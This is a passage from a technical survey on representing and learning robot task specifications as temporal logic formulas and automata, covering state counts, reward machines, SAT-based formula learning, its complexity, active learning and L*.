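| F(p₁ ∧ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₙ ∧ F qₙ) | every pᵢ happens, with qᵢ at that step or later | 3^n |

The abstract prints the third formula with pᵢ in place of qᵢ. This must be a misprint, since F(pᵢ ∧ F pᵢ) means the same as F pᵢ and would need only 2^n states. The introduction has the correct formula. The 3^n figure follows from a more general theorem. For independent chains of lengths n₁ to nₖ, with a different proposition for each sub-goal, the minimum number of states is (n₁ + 1)⋯(nₖ + 1). This again gives 11 states for one chain of ten, 36 for two chains of five, and 1,024 for ten chains of one.

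The first row looks surprising, because those events may also come in any order. The automaton can wait for p₁, then for p₂, and so on up to pₙ, and then start over. It can safely ignore a p₂ that arrives too early, since another one must come later. A sub-goal that the robot needs to reach only once offers no such guarantee, so the automaton has to record it whenever it happens. (The small automaton is of no use for finite traces, where G F p only concerns the last step.)

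Cichoń and colleagues also ran two translation programs, LTL2BA and SPOT. For two independent chains of three sub-goals, the smallest automaton has 4 × 4 = 16 states, but the programs produced automata with 25 and 31. A planner that uses a translator's output may therefore have more states to search than the task requires.

### When early steps are ignored

Under the lenient reading of the running example, an early c is harmless. For any partial order, a lenient automaton stays in its current state whenever it reads a sub-goal whose predecessors are unfinished. The earlier proof still applies, so the automaton needs one state per completed set, but it no longer needs a rejecting state for order violations. Cichoń and colleagues' chain formulas work this way.

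The formula is harder to adapt than the automaton. The lenient formula for the running example handles each precedence pair in a separate part. For a chain a, b, c, one might likewise require some b after a, some c after b and some c after a:

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F(b ∧ F c) ∧ F(a ∧ F c)

The trace b, a, c, b satisfies all three parts of the formula, yet it never contains a, b and c in that order, because the first b helps satisfy one part and the last b helps satisfy another. The nested formula F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) rules out this trace by requiring a single b that comes after a and before c.

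Nesting works for any partial order. Each sub-goal x has a formula that is true if x happens and the formulas of all its immediate successors hold from that point. The task formula is the conjunction of the formulas for the sub-goals that have no predecessor. This takes only one definition per sub-goal, but the task formula can become very long when written out in full, because the formula for a sub-goal with two immediate predecessors is repeated in both of theirs.

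A task might have ten stages of two sub-goals each, where the robot must finish both sub-goals of a stage, in either order, before it gets credit for the next stage. Under this lenient reading, the written-out formula mentions sub-goals 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 times, while the automaton has only 31 states, one for the start and three for each stage. The formula for the strict version has only 38 parts, made up of 36 untils and two Fs. Unordered tasks usually have a short formula and a large automaton, but under the lenient reading the formula can be larger than the automaton.

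### Two sub-goals at once

When several propositions can hold at the same step, the specification must define whether simultaneous sub-goals count as being in order. The formula ¬c U a allows c at the same step as a. An automaton for this reading adds all of a step's sub-goals at once and checks whether the result is a completed set. The formula ¬c U (a ∧ ¬c) requires c to come at a strictly later step than a, so the automaton must check that each sub-goal's predecessors were finished before the step began.

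Both versions have the same states as before, because traces with one sub-goal per step still occur and still distinguish all the completed sets. But the number of arrows grows. With ten unordered sub-goals completed one per step, there are 5,120 arrows between different states. If any combination can be completed at once, an arrow leads from each set to every larger set that contains it, which makes 58,025.

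Software often rules out steps in which the agent completes two subtasks at once. Levina and colleagues assume that the agent completes only one subtask from each unordered group per step. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a method that learns an automaton over sets of completed sub-goals from the orders that people demonstrate. The method records at most one new sub-goal per time step. If a person reaches two in the same instant, it can record the second at the next step only if that sub-goal's condition still holds, so it could miss a very brief event.

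### Sub-goals that can be undone

The derivation also depended on sub-goals staying finished, but in crafting tasks they often do not. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments in a Minecraft-like grid where an agent that carries wood across a tool bench automatically turns it into a plank, even if it still needs the wood.

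Allowing sub-goals to be undone can add many states. Suppose that every sub-goal has one event that achieves it and another that reverses it, that the robot can achieve a sub-goal only while all its predecessors are in place, and that all sub-goals must be in place at the end. Once the robot has finished, any selection of sub-goals can come undone, so all 2^n subsets can occur, including those that are not completed sets. The proof still shows that any two subsets need different states, because achieving what one of them lacks, in a permitted order, leaves the other incomplete. The ordering therefore no longer reduces the number of states, and a chain of ten sub-goals needs 1,024 states instead of 11.

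The increase disappears if reversing a sub-goal also reverses everything that depends on it. In a stack of ten blocks, pulling out the fourth brings down the six above it and leaves a stack of three. The blocks in place are always the lowest ones, from none to all ten, so 11 states are again enough. Another way to avoid the increase, as with the lamp and its switch, is to choose propositions that describe what is currently in place. If the task only requires everything to be in place at the end, two states are then enough for any number of sub-goals.

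Illanes and colleagues took a similar approach after finding that, in the crafting grid, an agent following a partly ordered high-level plan did no better than one that could choose freely among the high-level actions. They added a monitor that checks the current situation and works out which remaining part of the plan would still reach the goal. This improved the results considerably, although the agent still did not learn high-quality policies.

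### Several plans for one goal

A single partial order can also be too narrow, because different sets of steps may achieve the same goal. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of building a bridge. The agent can either collect wood and iron and take them to a factory, or collect wood and grass and take them to a toolshed. In both plans, it can collect the two materials in either order, so each plan has the same shape as the running example. One partial order cannot describe both plans, because it would require the agent to visit both the factory and the toolshed, when either is enough.

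Their method starts from a planning domain, which lists high-level actions and the facts that each action requires, adds and removes. For instance, building the bridge removes the fact that the agent has the materials. An algorithm searches for all partial-order plans, which are collections of actions with a partial order such that every permitted ordering reaches the goal. The method then combines these orderings into one reward machine. The machine advances when the agent's latest step continues at least one of the orderings and otherwise stays in its current state. It gives a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal.

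Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy for this machine is at least as good as the best policy for a machine built from one partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best policy for a machine built from one fixed sequence. This holds because adding plans never removes an available policy. They write of "higher rewards" in the abstract, but the theorem allows ties. The machine's best policy is the best possible for the goal only if the planning domain includes all the relevant steps. For example, if the domain leaves out grass, the machine cannot guide the agent to the rope bridge.

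The experiments covered three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. For each task, agents trained on ten maps of 41 × 41 cells for ten million steps. Agents with the full set of plans reached higher final rewards than agents with a single plan, whose results were combined, but they took longer to converge, especially on the gold-or-gem task.

The experimental design somewhat favours the larger machine. Varricchione and colleagues chose maps where different starting points suit different plans, and the combined results include agents whose plan was a poor fit. On the map they describe in detail, the agent with all the plans and the agent with only the gem plan each reached a gem in 60 steps. An agent told to fetch gold over a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one told to use an iron bridge never finished. So the main advantage of having all the plans,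 at least on this map, is that nobody has to know in advance which one is right.

The construction creates more states than necessary because each state is a whole sequence of situations. It separates "wood, then iron" from "iron, then wood", although the agent holds the same items in both cases. By its definition, the bridge machine has nine states, and merging those that end in the same situation would leave seven. The difference is small here, but for ten unordered sub-goals the same construction would produce 6,235,302 states where 1,024 are enough. Even after merging, the number of sets of completed sub-goals can be exponential, which a planner can sometimes avoid by working on the partial order directly. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of the plans instead of all of them, which would make the machine smaller but weaken the guarantee.

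## Learning a temporal logic formula from examples

The formulas so far came from someone who already knew the task. A learning system instead starts from a sample, made up of a finite set P of traces that fulfil the task and a finite set N of traces that do not. A formula is consistent with the sample if every trace in P satisfies it and every trace in N violates it. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gave the problem its usual form, which is to find a consistent formula with as few distinct subformulas as possible.

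The four runs from the junction, without the junction steps, form a small sample in which P contains a, b, c and b, a, c, and N contains a, a, c and b, b, c. The formula F a ∧ F b is consistent with this sample and has five subformulas: a, b, F a, F b and the conjunction. No formula with fewer is consistent. The full task formula also fits the sample, but it has 17 subformulas, so a learner that minimises size won't return it. Nothing in the sample supports the longer formula, since no run touches h or reaches c too early. Adding the rejected traces a, c, b, c and a, b, h, c would rule out F a ∧ F b, because both traces satisfy it.

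### Why the formula has to be small

Without the size requirement, the problem has a trivial solution. For each accepted trace u and rejected trace v, take the first step where they differ and write a formula φ(u, v) that describes u at that step, using a chain of X operators to get there. (If one finite trace is the beginning of the other, the chain tests whether a further step exists.) Then join the φ(u, v) for each u with "and", and join the results with "or". For the four runs this gives

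(a ∧ X b) ∨ (b ∧ X a)

This formula is consistent with the sample, but it only lists the differences between the runs. It rejects a good run (none, a, b, c) in which the robot waits one step before setting off.

Small formulas are less prone to overfitting, and a counting argument shows how many examples are enough to limit it. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study formulas built from F, G, X, "and" and "or". They measure size by the number of nodes in the syntax tree, counting repeated subformulas each time. With five possible inputs, their bound gives at most 40^k formulas of size k or less. If the examples are independent random draws, a formula that misclassifies more than 5% of traces fits all m examples with probability at most 0.95^m. The chance that any such formula of size up to k fits them all is therefore at most 40^k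 × 0.95^m. About 430 examples are enough to bring this below 5% for size 5, and about 1,540 for size 20, because the number needed grows only linearly with formula size. Demonstrations are rarely independent random draws, however, so the argument is a reason to prefer small formulas but doesn't guarantee that any particular one is accurate.

Neider and Gavran also expect people to understand small formulas more easily, a separate claim that needs evidence from readers. They impose no preference among formulas of equal size, although such formulas can differ in meaning. For example, (a U b) ∧ (b U a) and F a ∧ F b both have five subformulas and are consistent with the four runs, but the first rejects the run "none, a, b, c" and the second accepts it.

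### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

Neider and Gavran use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true/false variables that make a given propositional formula true. Their algorithm starts at size n = 1 and writes constraints that have a solution exactly when a consistent formula with n subformulas exists. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm increases n by one and tries again, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. The search must stop because n never needs to exceed the size of the trivial formula.

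The syntax constraints describe an unknown formula as n numbered nodes, one for each subformula. One group of variables records each node's label, which is a proposition or an operator, and two more groups record its left and right children. Every node must have exactly one label, and every node except node 1 must have exactly one left and one right child. The constraints ignore any child that an operator doesn't use. Children must have lower numbers than their parents, which prevents cycles. Node 1 must therefore be a proposition, and node n is the whole formula.

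The semantic constraints connect this unknown formula to the sample. For each trace, node i and step t, a variable y(i, t) records whether the subformula at node i holds at step t. If node i has the label a, y(i, t) must be true exactly when a is true at step t. If the label is "not" and the child is node j, y(i, t) must be the opposite of y(j, t). If the label is X, y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1), and on a finite trace it must be false at the last step. The constraint for U encodes the definition of until in the same way. Finally, y(n, 1) must be true for every trace in P and false for every trace in N.

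For the four runs the solver fails for n = 1 to 4. At n = 5 one solution is the following, with 1 for true and 0 for false at the three steps of each trace:

| Node | Label | Children | Values on a, b, c | Values on b, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | b | none | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 3 | F | 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 4 | F | 2 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 5 | ∧ | 3 and 4 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

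The first value in the bottom row is the verdict, so the formula accepts a, b, c and rejects b, b, c. The original paper uses infinite traces that end in a repeating block. The only significant difference is that X at the end of the block refers to the block's first step.

The number of variables grows with n² plus n times the total length of the traces, and the constraints grow faster. Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples generated from common specification patterns. Each trace had ten recorded steps, and the samples ranged from 50 to 5,000 steps in total. Beyond roughly 2,000 steps, or about 200 traces, the method often ran out of time. Their second algorithm solves the problem for small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With the default settings it finished on all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average, but it does not guarantee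 a smallest formula. Its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average, though about 70% were the same size.

Later programs mostly replace the solver with a search designed for temporal formulas. Neider and Roy describe one that collects common patterns such as F(q ∧ F r) and combines them, and another that checks huge numbers of formulas in parallel on graphics processors. They think the second may be the most scalable of all. Neither program is guaranteed to find a smallest formula.

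### Finding the smallest formula is hard

In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) proved that the problem is NP-complete for three restricted sets of operators, including the set with only F and "and". A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would therefore prove P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

A robot example illustrates their proof for formulas built from F and "and". In the one successful run, the robot starts at a dock and visits rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. Three failed runs follow the same route but skip rooms 1 and 2, rooms 2 and 3, and rooms 3 and 4. A formula such as F(2 ∧ F 3) is true of the successful run and false of any failed run that skipped at least one of the rooms it mentions. The shortest formula that separates the successful run from the failed ones therefore uses the smallest set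 of rooms that includes at least one skipped room from every failed run. Here the smallest set has two rooms, such as 2 and 3. Finding such a set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete in general.

Mascle and colleagues extended this to every combination of F, G, X, "and" and "or", without negation or until. For a fixed set of inputs, the learning problem is solvable in polynomial time if the combination contains none of four pairs: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", and G with "or". For every other combination, it is NP-complete, even with only two or three inputs. The easy combinations are too weak to express most tasks, because even a sequence of two sub-goals needs F with "and".

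Finding a nearly smallest formula is easier than finding the smallest one in some cases. For formulas built from X and conjunction, Mascle and colleagues found a fast algorithm that returns a formula at most three times the smallest size. They also corrected the earlier paper's claim that no fast algorithm could guarantee a factor better than about log n for n examples. For formulas built from F and conjunction, if the number of different inputs may grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below about ln n unless P = NP. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves that the problem is also hard for full LTL, which includes until, on infinite traces.

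These are worst-case results, so solvers may still do well on short formulas. But the results give us reason not to expect a method that always finds the smallest formula quickly.

### When every example is a success

Demonstrations usually show only successes, partly because some failures, such as a driver hitting a pedestrian, are too dangerous to demonstrate. If the set N of negative examples is empty, the formula "true" is consistent with any sample and no formula is smaller, so the learner returns a specification that allows everything. More demonstrations don't help, because "true" accepts them as well. The learner needs a criterion other than size that penalizes permissive formulas, and the three remedies below differ mainly in the source of that criterion.

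*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) looks for the strongest formula that accepts all demonstrations and has at most n subformulas. A formula is strongest if no other formula meeting these two conditions accepts a strict subset of the traces it accepts. One of the paper's algorithms starts from a permissive formula and generates artificial traces that the formula must reject, which pushes the search towards stronger formulas. Another encodes part of the comparison between formulas directly for the solver, and was about three times as fast on average.

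Only the size limit now prevents overfitting. Suppose the two demonstrations are a, b, c and b, a, c. With a limit of two subformulas, F c is an acceptable answer. With a limit of three, it is not, because X X c also accepts both demonstrations and is stronger. X X c requires c at exactly the third step, so a robot that pauses once on the way would fail. A third demonstration with a pause would rule out X X c. More than one formula can also meet the definition. With a limit of three, X X c and the useful formula G ¬h both qualify, but the algorithm returns only one answer.

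A Bayesian learner assigns every candidate formula a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula. Permissive formulas give each demonstration a lower likelihood because they spread their probability over more traces. Suppose that the demonstrator picks at random among the four-step traces that fulfil the task. With five possible inputs, there are 625 four-step traces, of which 60 visit a, b and c in any order and avoid h, and 20 fulfil the running example. Each demonstration therefore has probability 1/625 under "true", 1/60 under the unordered task and 1/20 under the running example. Three demonstrations favour the running example over "true" by a factor of about 30,500, but over the unordered task by a factor of only 27, which the prior can easily outweigh.

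Shah and colleagues use this approach with their three templates for bans, sub-goals and orderings. They use a rough rule that doubles the likelihood for each additional condition, instead of counting traces. They reported more than 90% similarity between the inferred and the true specification, both in a synthetic task and when people set a dinner table. An inferred specification can still be missing a ban when it scores this high. The templates make the search much smaller. Four propositions give 4 possible bans, 4 sub-goals and 12 orderings, which can be combined in about a million ways.

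The third remedy uses knowledge of what the demonstrator was trying to minimize. Neider and Roy describe a method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson that assumes the demonstrator was trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length, and searches for a formula that explains the demonstrations on that assumption. Suppose that the shortest route from a to b crosses h, and the demonstrator takes a detour of four extra steps. If the demonstrator is known to waste at most two steps, the detour is evidence for a ban on h. The method can therefore infer a safety constraint from very few demonstrations, whereas the size limit and the random-choice model cannot use the detour in a comparable way. But a ban on a place that no short route crosses does not affect the demonstrations, so the method cannot detect it. And if the demonstrator took the detour because of a slippery floor, which the chosen quantity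 does not account for, the learner will infer a ban that nobody intended.

### When the recording is unreliable

All of these methods assume that the traces are accurate. If a sensor misses a single visit to b, a good run appears in P as a, none, c, and F a ∧ F b is no longer consistent with the examples. Earlier work on noise mostly handled wrong labels, by letting the formula misclassify a limited share of the examples. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses errors inside the trace.

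One method replaces each recorded trace with a group of traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. For the two-step trace a, b with two propositions and k = 1, the group has five members. The learned formula must correctly classify at least one trace in each group, though the method can leave a limited share of the groups unexplained. The groups grow quickly. For a ten-step trace with four propositions, the group has 41 members for k = 1 and 821 for k = 2.

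The results are weak so far. In one test, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling), which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, cooling must be on at the next step. In three of four trials the method returned G(cooling → occupied), which reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature condition. Six further tests used standard patterns, and the method did not recover the true formula in any of the ten cases. For G ¬x it returned ¬x, which restricts only the first step. Fahim and colleagues argue that their formulas are closer to the truth than those of an older method, but they judge closeness by inspection and call the results preliminary. The design may be partly responsible. If each trace may stand for any of its neighbours, a formula has less to satisfy, so the preference for small formulas favours very simple ones. The experiments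 also allowed between 14% and 25% of the groups to go unexplained.

### Asking about the traces that matter

The formulas F a ∧ F b and (a U b) ∧ (b U a) fit the four runs equally well, but they disagree on the run "none, a, b, c". Asking a person whether that run is acceptable would eliminate one of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a complete learning method based on such questions.

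The learner lists all formulas up to a given size and nesting depth that are consistent with the labels so far. It takes a smallest one as its hypothesis and compares it with another formula from the list. If the two are equivalent, it discards the other formula without querying the teacher. Otherwise it finds a trace on which they disagree, has the teacher label it, and removes every formula that contradicts the label. The teacher therefore never has to read a formula. When all remaining formulas are equivalent to the hypothesis, the hypothesis must be equivalent to the target, provided that the target was on the list and every label was correct.

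Their opening example is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Every pickup must have a later delivery, with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The user first labels two runs, then says in plain language that a delivery should follow a pickup. The learner translates this hint into G(pickup → F deliver) and searches first among formulas compatible with it. At one point its hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver). The table compares three formulas, including these two, on three traces that the user labels during learning.

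| Trace | User | Hint | Hypothesis | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup, deliver | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| pickup and deliver together | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| pickup, pickup, deliver | reject | accept | accept | reject |

The second trace violates the target because no step follows the pickup. The third trace has two pickups followed by one delivery. It satisfies the hypothesis because the delivery comes after both pickups, but it violates the target, which requires a delivery immediately after the first pickup. The user rejects the trace, and the target becomes the new hypothesis. The learner still has to eliminate the remaining rival formulas, and it finishes after 16 labels in total, compared with 20 without the hint.

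Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 targets. Twenty concerned arbitrary traces over three propositions, and 16 concerned traces possible in one of four simulated environments, such as an office or a taxi grid. They ran the learner five times on each target, and it found an equivalent formula every time. Beyond an initial ten labels, it needed 6.2 more on average for arbitrary traces and 2.5 more in the environments. For the largest targets, it used 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten. The enumeration produced up to 5.1 million formulas, but so few labels can be enough because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, and 22 or 23 halvings reduce 5.1 million to one.

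The choice of traces matters more than the number of labels might suggest. When the learner compared its hypothesis with only three alternatives per round, it often stopped too early in the environments. Sixty random test runs then revealed only 3 of the 135 wrong hypotheses, because random behaviour rarely reaches the situations where the formulas differ.

The guarantee in an environment also covers only the runs possible in that environment. In the taxi grid, a delivery always requires an earlier pickup, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" are equivalent. A formula learned in that grid could be wrong in a building where objects also arrive by conveyor belt, without a pickup.

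A simulated teacher gave all the answers in these experiments, without error, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one. Hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but when the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints did not cause such a drop when they only changed the order of comparisons.

Formula size is the tighter limit. In Roy and Huang's measure, the pickup rule has size 7, and the running example has size 13 even without its redundant parts. Raising the size limit from 8 to 9 increased a test run to 31.4 million formulas, 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Each additional unit of size multiplied the number of formulas by seven or eight, and at that rate there would be around a hundred billion formulas up to size 13. Shah and colleagues' templates cover the same task with about a million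 combinations, so a restricted vocabulary may help more than a faster search for tasks of this kind.

### Formulas written by language models

People can often describe a task more easily than they can supply traces. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements from real software documents, along with two worked examples. Each model translated each requirement five times, in separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Newer models have since replaced these, so the kinds of error are of more lasting interest than the scores.

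Long requirements were not necessarily the hard ones. All 30 translations were correct for a requirement with several stopping conditions, whose wording closely matched an until. Only 5 of 30 were correct for a rule that an operator may override an automatic mode except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer was

G((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override)

where "override" means that the system permits an override. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so during EMCON this formula requires nothing and allows the override that the rule forbids. The missing part is a ban such as G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override).

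A labelled trace can catch this error without anyone reading the formula, because the user only has to reject a run in which the system permits an override during EMCON. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar combined the two kinds of input in 2020. Their program derives candidate formulas from a description and one example run, then asks the user about runs on which the candidates differ. Roy and Huang point out that this fails if the correct formula is not among the candidates. Four of the six models produced no correct formula for the override rule in five attempts, so a user choosing among the answers from any one of those four could not have reached a correct formula.

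## Learning an automaton from examples

A learner can also look for an automaton directly, without writing a formula first. Given a sample of good traces P and bad traces N, it needs a DFA that accepts everything in P and rejects everything in N. A tree-shaped DFA that does this is always easy to build. It has one state for each prefix of an example, plus a rejecting state for everything else, and it accepts exactly the traces in P. Like the trivial formula, this tree only stores the sample, so learners usually look for a consistent DFA with as few states as possible.

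Minimising the number of states favours different tasks from minimising the number of subformulas. For the four runs from the junction, F a ∧ F b is a smallest consistent formula, and its DFA has four states. But a two-state DFA that accepts traces with an odd number of visits to b also fits the runs, because each good run visits b once, while one bad run never visits it and the other visits it twice. No LTLf formula can express this rule, and it is a poor guess at the task, because a robot can satisfy it by going to b and stopping. Since an automaton needs only two states to track parity, a learner that minimises states needs examples that rule out parity.

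E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether a sample has a consistent DFA with at most k states is NP-complete. The problem is hard because, for most pairs of histories, the sample contains no continuation showing that they need different states, so the learner can choose whether to assign them the same one. Each choice restricts later ones, since two histories that share a state must still share one after both are extended by the same input.

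### Asking a teacher

In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes easy if the learner can ask questions. In her algorithm, L*, the learner asks a teacher whether particular traces fulfil the task and, from time to time, whether a proposed DFA is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a trace that the DFA misclassifies. For a task whose smallest DFA has n states, L* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples and runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the length of the longest counterexample, and n.

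L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills each cell with the teacher's verdict on the history followed by the continuation. It provisionally assigns histories with equal rows to the same state. If the same next input leads two such histories to different rows, L* adds a column that separates them. If extending a history by one input gives a row that matches no existing history's row, L* adds the extended history to the table. When neither case remains, the table defines a DFA, which L* proposes to the teacher. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds every prefix of that trace as a history.

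On the running example, with one possible choice of counterexamples, L* proposes four automata:

| Proposed DFA | States it wrongly merges | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state, rejects everything | all six | a, b, c |
| 4 states | start, got-b and failed | b, a, c |
| 5 states | start and failed | c, a, b, c |
| 6 states | none | none |

The final columns are the same five continuations that separated the six groups of histories under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, so L* finds that table by querying the teacher. The finished table has 56 rows and 280 cells, some of which concern the same trace. A simulator can provide that many labels quickly, but a person would find the work tedious. Judging a proposed DFA is harder still, because the teacher has to compare it with a task that nobody has written down.

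### Merging states

A learner with only a fixed sample can use state merging, a family of heuristics. *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues) applies state merging to robot demonstrations. The algorithm builds a tree of all the demonstrations and counts how many pass through each node. It then merges pairs of nodes, along with the branches below them. Each merge can make the automaton accept traces that nobody demonstrated. Versions of the algorithm differ in when they allow a merge. ALERGIA allows one if the demonstrations take each continuation from the two nodes at similar rates, while MDI tries the merge and keeps it if a score for the whole automaton improves.

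This is reliable with plenty of data. In one test, an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral reefs. The algorithm recovered the correct structure from 1,000 sampled traces, with transition probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones.

With five demonstrations, the result depended on a setting that controls how readily the algorithm merges states. The robot had to reach a charging station, avoid lava, and dry itself on a carpet before charging if it had been in water. A cautious setting produced a nine-state automaton that captured the drying rule but also required the robot to charge immediately after leaving the carpet, because it did so in every demonstration that used the carpet. An aggressive setting produced a two-state automaton that kept only the requirement to reach the charging station. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice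 of setting an open problem.

Their remedy requires someone to supply the safety constraint in advance. The algorithm tracks the state of the constraint's automaton at every node of the tree and merges two nodes only if these states are the same, so no merge can introduce a violation. With the aggressive setting, this gave a safe automaton with five states, compared with 13 when they learned the automaton first and combined it with the constraint afterwards.

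### From recordings to sub-goals

Baert and colleagues don't have to work out which states to merge, because they decide beforehand that each state of their automaton stands for a set of completed sub-goals. Their method starts from raw recordings instead of ready-made propositions, so it first has to find the sub-goals.

A recording lists the position of every object at each time step. The user specifies which groups of features can define a sub-goal, such as the three coordinates of one block. For each group, the DBSCAN clustering algorithm finds regions where the recorded values are dense, and the user doesn't have to specify how many there are. A block that sits still produces many nearly identical values, so the clusters mark its resting places. The method discards any cluster that overlaps a starting position and treats each remaining one as a sub-goal with a centre and a radius.

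It then turns each demonstration into a word by going through the recording in order and adding each sub-goal the first time the relevant features come within that sub-goal's radius. It never adds the same sub-goal twice, so it cannot represent a task that repeats one.

The method builds the automaton by reading each word and tracking the set of sub-goals completed so far. It adds a state for each new set and an arrow for each new way of reaching a known set. It marks the state at the end of each word as accepting, so an abandoned demonstration would make the automaton accept a half-finished task. The method also counts how often the demonstrations use each arrow and divides that count by the total for all arrows leaving the same state. Baert and colleagues interpret the resulting probability as the demonstrator's preference.

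In the main experiment, a camera on a robot arm recorded a person building two stacks of two blocks. From nine demonstrations, the method learned an automaton with six valid orderings, the correct number for two independent sequences of two steps. The arm planned to follow the most probable transition from each state. When the camera could not find the yellow block, the arm replanned twice and switched to other sub-goals, whereas a robot with one fixed sequence would have had to wait.

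A robot that follows the most probable arrow at each step can miss the most probable ordering. Suppose that three of ten demonstrations are a, b, c; three are a, c, b; and four are b, a, c. The robot first takes the arrow to a, which has probability 0.6, and ends up with an ordering of probability 0.3, although b, a, c has probability 0.4. Watanabe and colleagues avoid this by searching for the path with the highest total probability.

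Building the automaton took time linear in the number of demonstrations, since the method reads each word once, but the clustering step before it took exponential time. Both times grew linearly as the number of sub-goals rose from three to twelve, but those tasks were single sequences of stacking and restacking, which add only one state per sub-goal. A competing method based on a SAT solver timed out on tasks with more than three sub-goals, even though it was given the finished words. That method solves a harder problem, because it makes no assumption about what the states mean.

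### What the shared states assume

Suppose the two demonstrations are a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. The first creates states for the empty set, {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. The second adds {b} and {a, b, d}, for a total of seven. Both demonstrations pass through {a, b}, so the automaton also accepts a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, which follow one demonstration up to that state and the other after it. All four orderings get probability 1/4, so the method treats the two undemonstrated orderings as being as preferred as the demonstrated ones.

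This is correct if the permitted continuations depend only on which sub-goals are complete, as is usually true for stacking blocks. But if a and b are the arrivals of two guests, and c and d are serving the guest who arrived in a and the guest who arrived in b, respectively, then both demonstrations serve the guests in order of arrival, and both of the added orderings break that rule. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the histories a, b and b, a must lead to different states for this task, and the method cannot separate them however many demonstrations it is given.

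Learning the automaton directly also avoids translation, which can produce very large automata, but it doesn't make the automaton for a given task smaller. Ten unordered sub-goals still need 1,024 states, one for each set of completed sub-goals. The learned automaton may have fewer, but only if the demonstrations don't include some of these sets, and it then rejects valid orderings. Each demonstration passes through exactly one of the 252 sets of five sub-goals, so the learner needs at least 252 demonstrations to cover them all. For twenty sub-goals, it needs at least 184,756.

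The automaton cannot represent the ban on h, either. If no demonstration goes near h, no cluster forms there and h never becomes an input.

### Learning from the demonstrator's choices

Demonstrations contain more evidence than the order of sub-goals, because they also show what the demonstrator chose not to do. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use this to score candidate specifications without any negative examples. They compare the share p of the demonstrations that satisfy a specification with the probability q that an agent would satisfy it by acting at random in the same environment. For m demonstrations, the score is

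m × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

if p is at least q, and zero otherwise. The bracket measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. It follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming nothing about the demonstrator beyond the dynamics of the environment and the success rate. The specification "true" scores zero, because random behaviour always satisfies it.

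The score also allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy a specification that random actions satisfy once in 100 attempts. That specification scores 23.0. A stricter specification, which random actions satisfy once in 1,000 attempts, scores 25.1 even if one of the five demonstrations violates it, so it is about eight times as probable under the model.

Among specifications that accept the same demonstrations, the strictest always has the highest score, so the list of candidates has to exclude one that accepts exactly the five recorded runs, which would otherwise beat any sensible task. Their experiment used a list of 930 temporal formulas and the grid with lava, water and charging stations that Watanabe and colleagues later reused. The robot already had the rules that it must charge and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, the method found exactly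 the missing rule about drying before charging. It took about 95 seconds and computed q for only 172 candidates, because it could skip any candidate that a stricter one with the same successes was certain to outscore.

Watanabe and colleagues report that state merging took less than 0.01 seconds on the same five demonstrations. But the resulting automaton included the accidental rule about charging immediately after the carpet. The slower method could not learn this rule because its list of formulas had no "next" operator.

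### Conjecturing the missing labels

A fixed list is impractical when every DFA is a candidate. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) turns the problem back into learning from labelled examples by having the learner guess the labels.

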